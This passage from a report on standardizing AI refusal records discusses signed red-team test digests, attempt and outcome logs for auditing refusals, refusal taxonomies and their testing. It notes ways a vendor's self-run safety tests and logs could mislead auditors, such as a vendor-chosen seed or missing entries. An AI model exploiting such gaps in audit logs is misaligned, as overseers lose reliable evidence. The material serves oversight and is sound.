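3. Recompute the fingerprint of every logged event.
4. Confirm that no refused attack's log contains a forbidden event.
5. Recount the attacks and refusals.
6. Recompute the test identifiers from the run's *seed*, a value that changes with each run.

The seed prevents a vendor from presenting last month's log under a new seed. But the vendor chooses the seed, so it could still prepare a year of runs in one day and release them one at a time. Having an outsider choose the seed shortly before each run would prevent this.

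A valid digest can also record a failure. If an attack succeeds, the vendor marks it `unexpected_pass` and signs the file as usual, so a buyer has to check the count of refusals as well as the signature. Sabey acknowledges other limits. The vendor tests its own system, and the digest doesn't prove that customers use the tested version. It also contains no evidence about attacks outside the test set or behavior between runs.

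The draft is an individual submission for information only, not an IETF standard. The July 21, 2026 version expires on January 22, 2027. It doesn't define refusal categories, so it could support a shared record but couldn't replace one.

Kamimura's draft covers real requests instead of test attacks. The AI system logs an ATTEMPT before any safety check, then exactly one outcome: DENY, GENERATE or ERROR. An independent service keeps the entries in a log that allows additions but not changes, and returns a receipt for each. The auditor then checks a simple sum:

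```
attempts = denials + generations + errors
```

If a provider logged 1,000 attempts, 52 denials, 930 generations and 12 errors, six attempts have no outcome. Those six may still be running, or the logging may be incomplete. This check can't detect requests that the provider never logged, or attempts that somebody deleted along with their outcomes.

The three outcomes fit some refusals poorly. If a model analyzes the engineer's file but leaves out how the program survives a restart, neither DENY nor GENERATE is quite right. A polite refusal in prose could be recorded as GENERATE unless a second program recognizes it as a refusal. The example list of 11 risk categories mostly covers harmful images and text and has no category for malware, so the refusal she received would fall under OTHER.

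Kamimura published revision 04, another individual draft, on October 24, 2026. It expires on April 27, 2027. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside the organization that wrote the draft, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in this format.

### Unknown, unclassified and retired values

Any program that reads a refusal record will eventually receive a value its developer has never seen. Anthropic's *API versions* page warns that the company may add new values to such fields without releasing a new API version, as it did with its refusal categories during 2026. Client libraries can prepare for this. Oracle's Python library for its cloud services, according to *Forward Compatibility*, replaces any unrecognized value with UNKNOWN_ENUM_VALUE, and developers must write code for that case. The replacement keeps the program from failing, but the field no longer shows what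 the service sent.

The right response to an unfamiliar value depends on the field.

| What is unfamiliar | Safe response |
|---|---|
| An extra field | Ignore it |
| A policy area | Treat it as a refusal on an unknown subject |
| A deciding layer | Don't assume who can lift the refusal |
| A next step | Stop and ask a person |

Saha draws a similar line for agent actions. Software ignores unknown fields, but if it receives an unknown verdict, it must not act.

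"Unclassified" should be a permanent value, as null is at Anthropic, because no list will cover every subject people bring to a model. Without it, software and reviewers would force new cases into the nearest category, and nobody would notice that a new category was needed.

A retired code should stay in the documentation. Lumyn labels each one with the version in which it was deprecated and the code that replaces it. This works when one code replaces another but not when a category splits. If "hate and harassment" became two policy areas, nobody could sort the old records without reading the prompts again. The company should leave those records under the old code and start two new lines on its charts. It should never reuse a retired code for something else.

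The consequences of a refusal code can change while the code stays the same. Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform* release notes that customers would no longer pay for refusals that came before any output. By September, it was charging for them again in three categories, including "bio". A program that had stored "refusals are free" next to that code would have been wrong within months. Prices, fallback models and deadlines therefore belong in a separate, dated table that the company can update without changing the code's definition.

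### Who would maintain the list

A shared list needs somebody to approve additions and settle conflicts. Email's status codes needed this after different standards gave one code two meanings. Nottingham and Adrian's current draft would let anyone register a database of filtering incidents, first come, first served, although the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority could refuse deceptive entries. Saha's current draft would require a published specification and an expert's approval for each addition to the shared verdicts and reason codes.

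Names can be registered first come, first served, because two databases with different names do no harm. Policy areas need the stricter process because overlapping areas would make everyone's counts less reliable.

In their DNS work, Wing and colleagues define sub-codes for only two sources of policy, the network operator and the DNS server operator, and leave the rest to a registry. An AI registry could likewise start with who owns the rule (the provider, the customer or a government), because companies are more likely to agree on that than on the meaning of "cybersecurity".

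### Testing a taxonomy

Before a company builds software around its categories, it can test whether people apply them consistently. For example, two reviewers can independently label the same 100 refusals.

| | B: cybersecurity | B: another area |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cybersecurity** | 20 | 10 |
| **A: another area** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. To calculate Cohen's kappa, the company subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the largest value it could have had:

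```
observed agreement = (20 + 60) / 100            = 0.80
chance agreement   = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70  = 0.58
kappa              = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52
```

The chance figure comes from how often each reviewer uses each label, which here is 30% for cybersecurity and 70% for the rest. The correction matters most for rare categories, because two reviewers who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. If, out of 100 refusals, both reviewers chose "self-harm" for the same 2 and each also chose it for 2 that the other didn't, they would agree on 96, but kappa would be only 0.48.

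The company should calculate kappa separately for each field. If reviewers agree 90% of the time on each field (layer, policy area and next step), and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three for only about 73% of refusals. A single score for a combined code would look poor and wouldn't show which field reviewers disagreed on.

The share of refusals marked "unclassified" is also useful for testing the list of categories. If 80 of 1,000 refusals are unclassified and 30 of those concern one subject, that subject should probably have its own category. A share near zero doesn't prove the list is good, because reviewers may be forcing cases into categories that don't fit. Reading a sample from each category would show whether they are.

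The most practical test is how much time is lost when refusals are sent to the wrong place. Suppose the company tries two taxonomies on the same 1,000 refusals. A needless review takes 2 minutes, and the company estimates that a missed case takes 60 minutes to repair later.

| | Taxonomy A | Taxonomy B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless reviews | 50 | 118 |
| Missed cases that needed a reviewer | 10 | 2 |
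| All mistakes | 60 | 120 |
| Cost | 700 minutes | 356 minutes |

Taxonomy B makes twice as many mistakes as taxonomy A, but its total in minutes is about half as large. This result depends on how many minutes are assigned to each missed case. If that estimate were below 17 minutes, taxonomy A would have the lower total. For some subjects, such as self-harm, the harm from a missed case can't be measured in minutes, so the company should set a limit on misses for those subjects before it compares totals.

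The translation software also needs testing. Sabey's draft comes with sample files that all checkers must accept and altered files that they must reject for a stated reason. A company could keep a similar set of saved vendor responses, each paired with the record the software should produce from it. The set should include an invented category, an empty category and a refusal in the middle of a stream.

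### Objections to a standard now

AI companies' policies differ, so a shared label could make different decisions look comparable. Two providers might both report 1,000 "cybersecurity" refusals even though one blocks only requests to write malware and the other also blocks malware analysis. This is a strong argument against comparing providers by their totals, but a weaker one against shared fields, because the rule field can show that the two applied different rules. Saha's protocol likewise standardizes only the verdict and its reason, and leaves each company's policy private.

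Providers also have commercial reasons to resist a shared record. It would make it easier for customers to compare refusal rates and switch providers, and it would show how often a provider blocks work on competing AI models. Some providers might adopt the format but leave the unflattering fields empty. If the format required an explicit "unknown" in those fields, customers could still see what each provider withholds.

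The hardest objection to answer about standard policy areas is that they change quickly. Anthropic's list more than doubled during 2026, while Internet standards usually take years. The draft on filtered DNS had reached revision 27 and was in the publication queue in August 2026, and DNS filtering is a far more settled subject than AI safety. A fixed list of policy areas would probably be out of date by the time it was published. The deciding layer, the scope and the next step change more slowly, so companies could agree on those first and let each provider publish its own versioned list of policy areas.

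Several proposals already cover parts of the problem, and another could add to the confusion. Schrock, McGuinness and Saha each use different fields to describe what a refused agent can do next. Kamimura calls Sabey's draft complementary and suggests that some companies may use both, but doesn't map one to the other. A table matching the fields in the existing drafts would take less work than a new standard, and the engineer's company could use it to see which existing fields it can fill instead of inventing its own.
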